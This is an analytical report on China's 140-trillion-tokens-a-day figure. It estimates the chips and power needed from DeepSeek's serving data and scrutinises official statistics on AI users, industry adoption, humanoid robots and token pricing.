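Zheng prefers to count agents directly, using daily active agents, a measure that Baidu's founder, Robin Li, proposed. IDC estimates that there were 28.6 million active agents worldwide in 2025 and expects 79.4 million in 2026, Global Times reported. A similar series for China would test Liu's claim more directly than a token count, if it excluded agents that people had installed and then abandoned.

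## The chips and electricity that 140 trillion tokens a day require

Dividing the national total of daily tokens by the number a chip can process in a day gives an estimate of the chips required, and from that the electricity they use. Chinese agencies measure computing capacity and power use separately from tokens, so comparing the estimate with those measurements provides a rough check on the 140 trillion figure. The estimate has a wide range, mostly because some tokens take far more computing than others.

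### Why input is cheap and output is expensive

A chip processes input tokens in parallel. It fetches the model's weights from memory once and applies them to thousands of tokens, so the limit is how fast it can calculate. It generates output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, and it has to fetch the weights again at every step. Memory speed then becomes the limit, and much of the chip's calculating power goes unused.

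Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The rack takes almost a millisecond to read the model's 500 gigabytes of weights. Each read can produce one token for every user in a group of several hundred, instead of a single token for one user, which is called batching. The gains are limited because the rack must also read each user's stored context and do each user's calculations. In Epoch AI's basic model, they stop at about 870 simultaneous users if each sends 8,000 tokens, and at about 130 if each sends 25,000.

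Larger batches also slow down each reply. In one case from *InferenceX Articles*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second.

Caching input saves most of the computation needed to process it. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an hour of sampled requests to Kimi, the chatbot of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The average request had 8,590 input tokens and 182 output tokens, and a large enough cache could have supplied about half of the input. Coding agents resend much more input. In the test traffic in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and the servers took over 90% of the input from cache.

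Mooncake is the system that runs Kimi. Moonshot built it with researchers at Tsinghua University, including the computer scientist Zheng Weimin. It gives reading and writing to separate groups of machines:

1. A scheduler picks one machine to read and another to write, and loads any cached results the request can reuse.
2. The first machine processes the new input and sends its results to the second as it goes.
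3. The second machine adds the request to its current batch and writes the answer.

When the same machine reads prompts and writes answers, a long document can delay other users' answers. Using separate groups of chips for reading and writing can prevent this and lets operators tune each group for its own bottleneck. Huawei now makes a similar division between two versions of its Ascend 950 chip, one aimed at reading and the other at writing and training.

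When Qin and colleagues replayed records of real traffic with a stand-in model, Mooncake handled 75% more requests. At that rate, the same work would need 43% fewer chips. The paper's larger figure, a gain of up to 525%, comes from certain simulated cases. State television left out that qualification in November when, according to Yicai, it said capacity for long texts had risen more than fivefold.

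### An estimate from one day at DeepSeek

DeepSeek published unusually complete figures for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces them. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models read 608 billion tokens, of which 342 billion were cached, and wrote 168 billion. They ran on an average of 226.75 servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each, or 1,814 chips. (The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China to comply with US export rules.)

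The figures are consistent with one another. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, 1,814 chips cost $87,072 a day, exactly what DeepSeek reported. Multiplying the tokens by the R1 prices in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives about $562,100, close to DeepSeek's theoretical revenue of $562,027. DeepSeek also reported that a server reads about 73,700 tokens a second, including cached ones, or writes about 14,800. At those speeds, the day's work needs 95 servers for reading and 131 for writing, again about 227 in total.

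None of this proves the figures are true, but an outside team has reached similar speeds. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens a second per server on a cluster of 96 H100s.

The server split also implies that an output token needed about five times as much chip time as an average input token, since output made up 22% of DeepSeek's tokens but used 58% of its chips.

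Scaling up to the national figure takes four steps:

- 776 billion tokens ÷ 1,814 chips = 428 million tokens per chip per day, or about 4,950 a second
- 140 trillion ÷ 428 million = about 330,000 chips
- 330,000 chips × 1.3 kilowatts = about 0.43 gigawatts
- 0.43 gigawatts × 8,760 hours = about 3.7 terawatt-hours a year

The 1.3 kilowatts is an assumed figure for the chip, its share of the server, and cooling. It seems reasonable, because SemiAnalysis figures for the H200, a chip of the same generation, imply 1.37 kilowatts. The calculation gives about 73 watt-hours per million tokens. A day's tokens would take about 17 watt-hours for each of China's 602 million AI users, roughly one full charge of a smartphone.

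The figure of 330,000 chips is an average over the day. DeepSeek used 278 servers at its peak and moved machines to research at night. A national fleet with the same ratio of peak to average use would need about 400,000 chips. At the better estimate for March, 170 to 270 trillion tokens a day, the average would be between 400,000 and 630,000 chips.

### How the answer changes with newer chips and models

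DeepSeek's figures are now out of date. Its V4 models came out in April 2026, and software and chips have both improved since early 2025. The table applies newer throughput figures to 140 trillion tokens a day. The H200 and B200 rows use tests by SemiAnalysis, including those in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* and *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). The Huawei rows use estimates from *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) for a fleet of 16,000 Ascend chips drawing about 23 megawatts.

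| Chip and model | Traffic | Tokens a second per chip | Chips needed | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800, DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Real users, 2025 | 4,950 | 330,000 | 0.43 |
| H200, V4 Pro | Coding agents | 2,500–5,500 | 290,000–650,000 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Ascend, V4 Pro | Modelled | 2,200–3,500 | 470,000–720,000 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Ascend, mostly V4 Flash | Modelled | 8,000–12,300 | 130,000–200,000 | 0.2–0.3 |
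| B200, V4 Pro | Coding agents | 43,700 | 37,000 | 0.08 |
| B200, V4 Pro | Fresh prompts | 1,100 | 1.5 million | 3.2 |

The two B200 rows differ by a factor of 40, although they use the same chip and nearly the same model. Part of the gap comes from software improvements between June and August. Most of it probably comes from differences in traffic, because the June test appears to have used prompts of 8,000 new tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens, whereas agents mostly resend text that is already in the cache. A national total that includes reread input could therefore rise a great deal with little extra hardware.

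The share of tokens that are output has a smaller but still important effect. At DeepSeek's 2025 speeds, with the same share of input cached, processing 140 trillion tokens a day would take about 190,000 chips if 2% of the tokens were output, as in the earlier 30-step agent task, and about 530,000 if half were.

Model size can change the answer by a similar amount. Cunningham's theoretical limit for the 16,000 Ascends is 24 trillion tokens a day with V4 Flash, the smaller model, but 6.9 trillion with V4 Pro. The type of chip also matters. In a test of short, fresh chats with R1, a B200 processed 2,701 tokens a second and an H200 processed 422, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · GPU 对比*.

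The highest published speeds are less useful for estimating how many chips China needs, because they are peak benchmark results and US export controls mean that relatively few of China's chips are likely to be Nvidia's newest. vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for running models, reports up to 130,000 tokens a second per chip on V4 Pro with agent traffic. At that speed, 12,500 chips would be enough for the whole country.

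A reasonable estimate of the power needed for 140 trillion tokens a day is 0.2 to 1 gigawatt, or about 2 to 9 terawatt-hours a year. All of these figures are for text. Video models typically refine a whole clip over many passes, so a video token could take much more computing than the table suggests.

### Comparison with China's computing capacity

China had 47 AI computing facilities in the 10,000-chip class at the end of March, according to *Libro azul de Wuzhen*. That implies at least roughly 470,000 chips, enough for the 330,000 in the DeepSeek estimate. The number available to run models could be lower, because these facilities also train models, or higher, because some may have many more than 10,000 chips and companies also run models in smaller centres.

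The industry ministry's capacity figure is a better guide. Xinhua reported 2,185 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of June, up 177% in a year. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. If growth was steady, capacity was about 1,700 exaflops at the end of March. An H800 can do about a thousandth of an exaflop in 16-bit arithmetic, so if the ministry's figure is also for 16-bit arithmetic, that capacity equals about 1.7 million H800s. Processing 140 trillion tokens a day would have needed about a fifth of them.

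The capacity figure also helps rule out the most demanding cases. If all 140 trillion of China's daily tokens came from short, fresh chats on H200s, at 422 tokens a second per chip, serving them would take 3.8 million chips, more than twice the reported capacity. The June count of 500 trillion tokens a day is physically possible, because at DeepSeek's 2025 speeds it would take 1.2 million H800s, a little over half of June's capacity.

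### Comparison with data-centre electricity

In mid-September the China Electricity Council, an industry body, said that internet data services had used over 60 terawatt-hours so far in 2026, up more than 40%, according to a state television report carried by the business news site 财经网. The report did not specify the months covered. *El consumo de electricidad de los servicios de recarga en China* (2026) gives 49.4 terawatt-hours for the first half, and China Daily's *Power use up in EV charging sector* (2026) gives 9.9 for July. Those add up to 59.3, and the total to the end of August would have been about 69, so the council's figure probably covers January to July, with a small revision.

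A later official release, the National Energy Administration's (国家能源局) *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), puts electricity use by internet data services at 89.2 terawatt-hours from January to October, up 40.8%. That was 1% of all the electricity China used.

The first-half figure, which includes March, works out to an average of 11.4 gigawatts. The DeepSeek estimate of 0.43 gigawatts is less than 4% of that, and even 1 gigawatt would be about 9%. Data centres in Gui'an New Area, a district in the south-western province of Guizhou, used 3.37 terawatt-hours from January to October, according to 每经网's *前10月全社会用电量同比增长3.7% 制造业不断向新而行* (2026). That is an average of 0.46 gigawatts, more than the DeepSeek estimate for the whole country.

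Most of the remaining electricity probably goes to work that produces no tokens for users. Data centres store files, stream video, and run websites and payment systems. Training AI models can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and idle chips still draw power. The 140 trillion figure may also leave out some AI use.

In the first half of 2026, internet data services used about 15 terawatt-hours more electricity than a year earlier, an average increase of 3.5 gigawatts. State television linked the increase to growing demand for computing. On the DeepSeek estimate, however, token use would account for only 0.43 gigawatts, about an eighth of the increase, even if China had used no tokens in early 2025. The electricity data are therefore compatible with 140 trillion tokens a day, but also with a figure several times higher.

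### The shortage of computing power

China's AI computing capacity grew 2.8-fold in the year to June, while ByteDance's token use grew more than tenfold. Epoch AI found a similar gap worldwide: capacity for running models grew about 3.4-fold a year, while demand grew about tenfold by its rough measures. More efficient software and more cached input can close part of the gap, which is why state television presented Mooncake as a way to get more from existing chips.

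Chinese companies were already short of chips before usage grew in 2026. Qin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many providers faced severe overload at peak times and usually could not add machines. Their system, Mooncake, therefore predicts whether a machine will be free to generate an answer and, if not, rejects the request before using computing power to read it. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek coped with limited computing power in 2025 by capping the length of requests and batching more users together, which slowed its replies.

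There could be a shortage even though computing facilities were only 71.4% utilized, according to ministry figures reported by Xinhua, because services need spare machines for busy hours. DeepSeek's average machine use was 82% of its peak on the day it described, although it moved idle machines to other work. Some of the unused capacity may also be too old or too far from users for chatbots and agents.

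US export controls make the shortage worse by restricting sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. Cunningham estimates that three to five Ascend chips match one Nvidia B300 in running models. Electricity is less of a problem, since the newest Ascend chip, the 950DT, uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300. The older 910C uses about three times as much. These estimates come largely from Cunningham's model. The figure of 16,000 Ascends comes from a leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder.

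Cunningham concludes that the controls slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but may not determine what they can build. The evidence on running models supports this. Shan and colleagues report that Huawei chips have served part of DeepSeek's API since V4's release. Other domestic suppliers are also growing, and Cunningham puts Cambricon's 2025 shipments at 142,000 AI chips.

### Token factories

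Local governments are now promoting "token factories", data centres that charge customers by the token instead of renting them chips. The operator supplies the hardware, installs the models and tunes the service. *China rolls out 'token factories' to drive AI economy* (Beijing Review, 2026) reports that Beijing's first can produce up to 1.4 trillion tokens a day in its initial phase. That is 1% of the blue book's figure, and at DeepSeek's 2025 speeds, producing that many would take only about 3,300 H800s and 4 megawatts.

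The factory is small even compared with Beijing's own token use. Three weeks before the blue book repeated the NDA's March figure, Beijing Review attributed the June count of over 500 trillion to the agency. It also quoted a city official as saying that more than half of those calls came from Beijing. On those numbers, the factory's first phase could handle at most 0.6% of the city's use.

Other regions are trying different approaches. Inner Mongolia, which has plenty of renewable power, opened a token trading platform in May, and the southern city of Nanning wants to sell AI services to South-East Asia.

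Beijing's plan for 2026 to 2028 calls for grading token factories on throughput, the wait for the first token, energy overhead and the share of input that comes from cache. Using cached input saves electricity, but an operator could also raise its cache share and throughput by serving agents that resend the same text many times.

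## AI adoption in banks, public services and factories

The blue book also describes AI use in sectors from banking to manufacturing. The fullest press account, *Libro azul de Wuzhen*, mixes the blue book's claims with those of CNNIC's newer report, published on 29 September. The figures of 700 million users and of AI use in over 30% of larger manufacturers both come from CNNIC. The table separates the main claims by source.

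| Claim | Report | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 602 million users, end of 2025 | Blue book, matching an earlier CNNIC survey | People who used generative AI in the past six months |
| Over 700 million users, mid-2026 | CNNIC, September | The same, by estimate |
| AI in over 30% of larger manufacturers | CNNIC, September | Firms, with no stated definition of use |
| Over 90% accuracy on a public hotline | Blue book | One system in Liaoning province |
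| 21.2 billion yuan for business agents, 915 billion for embodied AI | Blue book | Market size in 2025 |
| 924 AI services filed, 573 registered | Blue book | Entries on regulators' lists, June 2026 |
| Over 330 humanoid robot models | Blue book | Products launched in 2025 |

### How CNNIC counts users

CNNIC's figure of 602 million comes from a telephone survey of mainland residents aged six and over. For mobile phones, the surveyors take every number prefix in a city, add four random digits and dial the resulting numbers in random order. They do much the same for landlines, including those in student dormitories. They then weight the answers so that the sample matches official population statistics.

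CNNIC gives a maximum sampling error of 0.64 percentage points at 95% confidence for shares such as internet penetration. It doesn't state the overall sample size in its account of the method, but a simple random sample would need about 23,000 people for that margin. Across the whole population, 0.64 points is about 9 million people, so sampling error alone could put the true number of generative AI users anywhere from 593 to 611 million. The margin doesn't cover errors from people who refuse to answer or who don't realise they have used generative AI inside another app.

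The definition of a user matters more than the sampling error. CNNIC counts anyone who has used a generative AI product or service in the past six months, so someone who asked a chatbot one question counts the same as a programmer who works with an agent all day.

People who used AI companies' own apps spent an average of 143.2 minutes in them in December 2025, or less than five minutes a day, according to data from the firm QuestMobile in CNNIC's report. The averages that month were 34.7 minutes for AI features inside other apps and 5.7 minutes for phone makers' assistants.

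The blue book also gives a 176.7% rise in the time people spent on generative AI apps, according to 欧阳. CNNIC reported the same percentage for December 2025 compared with a year earlier, an increase of 510 million hours. The total was therefore about 800 million hours. Time spent on short video grew by only 14.1% over the same period, but that added 9.43 billion hours, more than 18 times as many.

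Dividing the 800 million hours by the average of 143.2 minutes gives a rough estimate of 335 million app users in December, if both figures cover the same apps. That is a little over half of CNNIC's 602 million. The rest may have used AI on a website or inside another app, or not at all that month.

Students are the largest group of generative AI users, at 30.1%, followed by company managers and office staff at 16.2%. Factory workers make up 1.3%. Among all users, 76.0% said they use it to answer questions, 47.8% to make or edit images and video, and 32.5% for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides. Another use, code, was mentioned by 10.8%, or about 65 million people. Most of these uses could be for school or leisure rather than work, so the user count doesn't measure adoption by businesses.

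### The newer figure of 700 million

According to CNNIC's surveys, 17.7% of the population used generative AI in December 2024, 36.5% in June 2025 and 42.8% in December 2025. 环球网's *5.15亿用户超九成选择国产大模型,中国AI产业迈入应用新阶段* (2025) mistakenly describes the June figure as a share of internet users. The 515 million users at that time were about 46% of internet users.

The mid-2026 figure is less certain. In *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, 王 (2026) qualifies the 700 million with 据测算 ("by estimate"). 央视新闻's article of the same title (2026) omits this qualifier and says the report is based on the latest survey data. But its percentages for answering questions, images and video, text, and work summaries match December's to the decimal point. At least part of the September report therefore reuses the older survey, and the 700 million may be a projection from it.

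The estimate is plausible. It requires about 100 million new users in six months, compared with 87 million in the six months before.

The Spanish story also reports that the use of AI assistants and office tools more than doubled in a year. 央视新闻 specifies that this is the number of times people used them. The number of users rose by about 36% over the same period, so a doubling would mean that each person used them about 50% more often on average, which is far less than the growth in tokens per user.

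### Why service filings measure supply

A company that offers a generative AI service in China files it with the national internet regulator. A developer whose app or feature calls a model already on file registers that app or feature with the regulator's local office instead. The blue book's 924 filings and 573 registrations are running totals.

| Date | Filed | Registered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 538 | 263 |
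| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 924 | 573 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |

The lists show how many services developers have put through the process. A chatbot with 100 million daily users and one with no users each add one to the total. Because the totals are cumulative, they may still include services that have closed. A model that a bank or factory uses only internally may never appear on the lists.

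Filings averaged about 29 a month in the first half of 2026, then about 94 a month in July and August. Demand for AI is unlikely to have tripled that suddenly. According to 李, the authorities ran a campaign against violations including failure to file and register. This may have led existing services to file, but she does not say when the campaign took place.

### Banks and smaller firms

The blue book's banking example is China Merchants Bank, a large commercial bank. It has built a system that combines computing infrastructure, models and applications so it can train and deploy models for banking more quickly.

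The Spanish story doesn't report how many employees use the system, which tasks they use it for or what results it has produced. This is therefore evidence that one large bank has invested in the means to build AI tools. To judge adoption, a reader would need to know how many of those tools staff use every day, what share of loan files or customer enquiries passes through them, and how often a person must correct the output. Even good results at this bank would be weak evidence about small rural banks, which have far less money to spend on technology.

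Smaller firms can rent the kind of AI systems that large banks build for themselves. In Wuhu, a city in the eastern province of Anhui, a local platform offers models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen through standard interfaces. Companies do not need to develop a model or buy chips, and they can switch models without rewriting much of their software. This removes an obstacle to adoption, but the story does not give the number of companies that use the platform or pay for it.

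Small and medium-sized enterprises are a very large potential market for AI. CNNIC counted 64.69 million of them at the end of 2025, nearly three-quarters of which were micro-businesses. It does not give the share that use AI, although it surveyed 5,687 of their employees by telephone about business conditions, staffing and pay. Adding a question about AI to that survey would fill the gap at little expense.

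In the survey, 13.9% of internet users with jobs said their work was related to AI in December 2025, up 3.1 percentage points in six months. "Related to AI" could mean building, selling or using it. Even so, the share is far below the 42.8% of the population who had used generative AI, which suggests that much of that use happened outside work or was a minor part of people's jobs.

Industry analyst Liu Dingding said that companies will keep investing after a trial only if they see AI saving money or helping them do more work. By that test, the number of companies still paying a year after joining the Wuhu platform would be a much more useful measure than the number that signed up.

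### The Liaoning hotline

Chinese residents call 12345 for non-emergency public services, such as street light repairs. According to *Libro azul de Wuzhen*, an AI agent in the north-eastern province of Liaoning helps route these requests to the right departments with over 90% accuracy and has cut response times by 30%.

The story gives no baseline for either number. The agent's 90% accuracy would be an improvement if staff used to send 85% of requests to the right department, but it would mean twice as many mistakes if they used to get 95% right. The figure also depends on who decides which department was right, because the agent could look accurate if departments accept requests that belong elsewhere.

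"Response time" is similarly vague. It could mean how long a caller waits for an answer, how long the request takes to reach a department, or how long the department takes to fix the problem. If sorting a request takes an hour and the repair takes five days, cutting the sorting time by 30% saves 18 minutes, while cutting the whole process by 30% saves about a day and a half.

Other changes may have contributed to Liaoning's 30%. Officials in Yongchuan, a district of Chongqing, cut the number of different forms local staff handle each month from over 100 to just over 10 by sharing data between departments, CNNIC reported. If Liaoning also reorganised its hotline while introducing the agent, some of the 30% would have come from that.

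The hotline could settle most of this by having staff and the agent separately sort the same few thousand past requests. Reviewers would then grade the results without knowing which were the agent's.

AI is also part of Beijing's effort to improve its own 12345 line, according to CGTN's *AI-Powered hotline* (2026). In the southern city of Shenzhen, AI "digital employees" cover 240 kinds of task, according to CNNIC. They are credited with cutting the time for checking official documents by 90% and raising the accuracy of sorting residents' requests to 95%, again with no starting level given. CNNIC presents Shenzhen's system as a response to national guidelines of October 2025, but the news story it cites is from February of that year. The results therefore come from the system's first few weeks, which are a poor guide to routine work.

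CNNIC also reports that AI chat and robots have taken over nearly a third of human staff's work in government services, and that automatic dispatch and checking have replaced nearly half of the manual work. CNNIC doesn't name the places or the period. A system can also divert a call without solving the caller's problem, and the statistics may not distinguish callers who got an answer from those who gave up.

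Consumers have grown more frustrated as companies use AI to answer product enquiries, explain charges and handle after-sales problems, according to China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026). By November, chatbots were failing enough customers that new rules aimed to fix the problem, according to Beijing Review's *The AI service paradox* (2026). Government hotlines may do better than these businesses, but the complaints show that AI can be in routine use and process many tokens while still giving poor service.

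### AI in factories

CNNIC's figure of over 30% of manufacturers was already public before September. Wang Weiming, chief engineer of the industry ministry, gave it at a State Council press briefing, which Xinhua reported on 3 August. The figure covers manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, or about $3 million. Neither Xinhua nor CCTV News names the survey behind it or explains what a company must do to count as using AI.

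The revenue threshold of 20 million yuan excludes most of the sector. By CNNIC's figures, China has about 6 million small and medium-sized manufacturers, and many of them must fall well below it. Smaller firms are probably less likely to use AI, so the share of all manufacturers using it should be lower than 30%.

According to CNNIC's September report, manufacturers now use AI at every stage of factory work, from research and design to production, quality inspection and maintenance. That doesn't indicate how many manufacturers use it at each stage. Under a loose definition of adoption, a factory with one inspection camera would count the same as one where software plans the entire production line.

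An independent survey by IDC found that the share of Chinese industrial companies using large models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025, according to CNNIC's report, which took the figures from a government web page of August 2025. IDC's 2025 figure is more than one and a half times the ministry's, and about a year older. The two are hard to reconcile because large models are only one kind of AI, so the share of companies using them should be smaller than the share using any AI.

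The figures most likely differ because the surveys covered different companies. IDC may have questioned mostly large ones, or firms that already buy a lot of technology. It may also have counted trials, whereas the ministry counted only established use. A jump from 9.6% to 47.5% in a year seems too fast for routine factory use, but it is believable for companies trying out AI after DeepSeek's models became popular in early 2025.

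Industry uses large models more for research and design (33% of uses) and management (32%) than for production (24%), CNNIC reported.

Xinhua reports that visual inspection systems can detect defects measured in micrometres and work at least six times as efficiently as people. It also reports that AI models that screen candidate molecules in drug research have shortened the work before clinical trials by 40%. It does not name a factory in either example.

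A sixfold gain in inspection speed can have a modest effect on a whole factory. Suppose inspection takes 10% of the time to make a product. Doing it six times as fast cuts that to 1.7% of the original time, so the total falls by about 8%. The benefit could be larger if inspection is the bottleneck, or if better inspection reduces waste and returns.

The ministry also grades smart factories. Wang Weiming counted over 56,000 at the basic level, over 9,000 at the advanced level, over 500 at the "excellent" level and 15 at the top. The advanced group is growing, as 李 puts it at just over 7,000 for 2025. These totals don't show how many factories use AI, because a "smart" factory may rely mainly on sensors and ordinary software.

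According to CNNIC, AI has reached over 70% of the top factories' business activities, and these factories have built up more than 6,000 specialised models. If all of those belong to the 15 factories that Wang counted, they average about 400 each, so many of the models must be small ones for a single machine or product.

Small models of this kind may use no tokens. A program that sorts photographs of circuit boards into good and bad, for example, doesn't need a language model. Factories could therefore use AI heavily and add little to the 140 trillion figure, so the growth in tokens is weak evidence that AI has spread through manufacturing.

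### The "AI Plus" targets

China's government launched its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy. The plan aims for 70% "penetration" of AI agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, according to dig.watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026), an account of a January panel discussion. The panel left open the question of how to measure these percentages.

If the targets referred to people, the 2027 target would be within reach. CNNIC's estimate for mid-2026 is just over 50% of the population, up about 7 percentage points in six months. Three more rises of that size would bring the share to about 71% by the end of 2027. The 2030 target would be much harder to reach, because 90% of the population is about 1.26 billion people, and only 1.125 billion were online at the end of 2025.

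If the target referred to companies, the share of larger manufacturers using AI, which the ministry puts at 30%, would have to more than double in a year and a half. IDC's figure of 47.5% would make the target look much closer, so the choice of survey could determine whether the government appears to be on track.

None of these figures is broken down by agent use. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a generative AI user but has not used an agent. Counting only agent users would put the share of the population far below 50%.

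The panel's moderator, Guan Xin of CGTN, cited another survey in which 87% of Chinese companies planned to increase their AI investment in 2025 and more than half reported faster deployment. She did not name the source. Planned spending is also weak evidence of use, since staff may not use the AI services their company buys.

### Two very different market sizes

The blue book puts the 2025 market for business AI agents at 21.2 billion yuan ($3.17 billion). It puts the market for embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines, at about 915 billion yuan, 43 times as much. The embodied AI market grew by 20.4% in a year, according to 新华网.

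Neither 新华网 nor state television's account on 中国网 explains what the larger figure includes or who calculated it. Humanoid robots can't make up most of it. CNNIC expects Chinese companies to make over 100,000 of them in 2026. At an assumed 200,000 yuan each, 100,000 robots would cost 20 billion yuan, about 2% of the embodied AI market in 2025.

A rise of 20.4% to 915 billion yuan implies that the market was already worth about 760 billion yuan in 2024, which looks like a large, established industry. Industrial robots, vehicles with driver-assistance systems and drones may all be included, because they combine sensors, software and movement. If the figure uses the full price of each machine, a car with a small amount of AI could add 150,000 yuan to the total.

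The 915 billion yuan figure for embodied AI probably includes machinery that CNNIC's figure for the core AI industry leaves out. CNNIC puts the expected size of China's core AI industry in 2025 at over 1.2 trillion yuan. If embodied AI were part of that, it would make up about three-quarters, leaving only a quarter for all chips, cloud services, chatbots and other software.

The agent figure, by contrast, may understate use, because a market estimate normally covers what customers buy and would miss agents that a bank or an internet company builds for its own staff. The press reported that the market "leapt" to 21.2 billion yuan but didn't give the 2024 level, so its growth can't be compared with the growth in tokens. Comparing the sizes of the two markets gives almost no indication of whether Chinese businesses use more AI in software or in machines.

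### What the robots can do

Over 140 Chinese companies made complete humanoid robots in 2025 and launched more than 330 models, according to the blue book. CNNIC had published the same numbers in February, taken from a government press conference. CNNIC's September report gives a figure of over 400 models for the first half of 2026.

These are counts of companies and products, and many of the products may exist only in small numbers. The blue book mentions humanoid robots in manufacturing, public services and emergency response, but the Spanish story doesn't report how many work in each field or what tasks they do.

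On the day the blue book came out, Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, told a forum in Wuzhen that the "last millimetres" were the greatest obstacle for embodied AI. The leading models can already plan what to do in a physical space, and robots can reliably pick up objects. But robots still struggle with finer work, such as taking a smartphone apart or threading a needle, because the models can't yet turn a plan into precise enough movements.

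Wang says humanoids lack precision, which limits the factory work they can do. Fitting a connector inside a phone requires that precision, while moving boxes between shelves requires a reliable grip. Because Wang sells robots and has reason to praise them, his account of their weaknesses deserves more weight than his prediction that 2027 will probably be a turning point. Unitree is working on the problem with a project in which models improve through repeated training and testing, with less manual programming.

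IDC's research on dexterous robot hands also suggests that industrial use is still exploratory. Demand comes mainly from humanoid makers, research and education, and projects that collect data to train robots. Excluding hands that companies make for their own robots, IDC expects worldwide shipments of about 25,000 in 2026, over 85% of them from Chinese suppliers.

At two per robot, 25,000 hands would equip 12,500 robots, an eighth of the 100,000 humanoids that CNNIC expects China alone to produce. The rest must have hands made in-house, simpler grippers or no working hands. A forecast of robot production is therefore a poor guide to how many machines could do skilled manual work.

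Completed rides are a better measure of adoption for driverless taxis than factory shipments are for humanoid robots, because each ride serves a customer, while a shipped humanoid may go to a laboratory, a showroom or a production line. Baidu's driverless taxi service had completed over 17 million rides by November 2025, according to CNNIC.

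## Prices, revenue and whether more tokens mean more value

Chinese officials treat the token as a unit of trade as well as a measure of activity. Liu Liehong called it the "settlement unit" between technology and commercial demand and the "value anchor" of the intelligent age at the March forum where he first gave the 140 trillion figure, according to 环球网. Gordon places the first phrase at the press conference a day later. Liu reasoned that companies can measure, price and trade tokens, which gives them a way to make money from AI, according to ChainCatcher's *China's daily Token call volume has increased more than a thousand times* (2026).

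A unit used for billing doesn't necessarily measure value. A kilowatt-hour costs a customer the same whether it runs a ventilator or heats an empty room. But Liu also uses token counts as evidence of value. In March he took rising token use as a sign that data was producing more value, and on 20 November he told a computing conference in Changsha that tokens make the value of data visible, according to 每经网.

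More tokens may not mean more value. Hu Jianbo, who heads the NDA's research institute, said a million tokens may be worth only a few yuan in general conversation but ten or even hundreds of times as much in medicine or finance, 中国城市报 reported. If the difference is a hundredfold, 1% of the tokens could be worth about as much as the other 99%.

### Token trading and exports

In June the NDA proposed exploring token trading and building a token-based system for pricing data, according to 证券时报. Its deputy head, Yu Ying, said in July that the agency also wanted the market to accept "paying for high-quality data", 每经网 reported. In Liu's view, training turns an industry's data into a service that a company can meter in tokens and charge for by the call, so income from tokens becomes income from data.

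Local governments are already building markets and paying subsidies. Guangdong opened a token trading and service centre on 30 July to work on common standards and outside audits. Guizhou gives companies up to 500,000 yuan towards the tokens they buy. Chongqing's plan for 2026 to 2028 calls for settlement rules and separate token products for general, industry-specific and single-purpose use. The city also wants state-owned companies to explore ownership rights in tokens and form "token asset pools", according to 钛媒体's *重庆：探索制定词元交易标准和词元结算规则* (2026).

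It is unclear what such a pool would contain. A model processes tokens only when someone sends a request, so nobody can stockpile them to sell later. A customer can hold a right to use a particular model up to some limit, but that right loses value when a better or cheaper model comes out. Liu seems aware that the market lacks basic rules. In Changsha he promised standards for metering, billing and quality, and warned against low-quality duplicate construction.

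Liu also promotes "token exports", in which foreign customers pay for models running on Chinese computers and electricity. Cheng cites industry estimates that electricity worth about 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour as a direct export can be worth up to 22 times as much, or about 11 yuan, when sold as AI services. DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour for a chip drawing 1.3 kilowatts comes to about 10 yuan per kilowatt-hour, so most of the added value would cover the cost of chips, and many of the best chips are imported.

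Some exports already exist. MiniMax earned 70% of its $79 million revenue abroad in 2025, according to Gordon, or about $55 million.

### What a million tokens costs

The average price of Chinese models almost doubled, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, according to CAICT's October report. Typical foreign models released in 2026 averaged about 117.8 yuan, nearly nine times as much. According to The Paper, CAICT "normalised" the prices, meaning it converted each company's way of charging to a common basis, but the story doesn't give the unit.

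The 6.8 yuan price is almost certainly per million tokens. It fits the range in CAICT's previous edition, where most Chinese models were priced below 10 yuan per million tokens, according to Software Engineering 3.0 Era's *2025 Large Model Service Performance Report*.

The previous edition also gave prices of 70 yuan for Claude Opus 4.5 and 33.7 yuan for GPT-5.2, which are enough to work out the formula. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.5. At three input tokens to one output token, the average is $10 per million, or 70 yuan at 7 yuan to the dollar. OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.2, $1.75 and $14, give 33.7 yuan by the same method.

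If CAICT kept this formula, its 13.46 yuan is the price for a customer whose tokens are three-quarters new input and one-quarter output. The figure is probably also an average of list prices, because CAICT monitors services, not sales. So an expensive model with few customers may count as much as a cheap one with millions.

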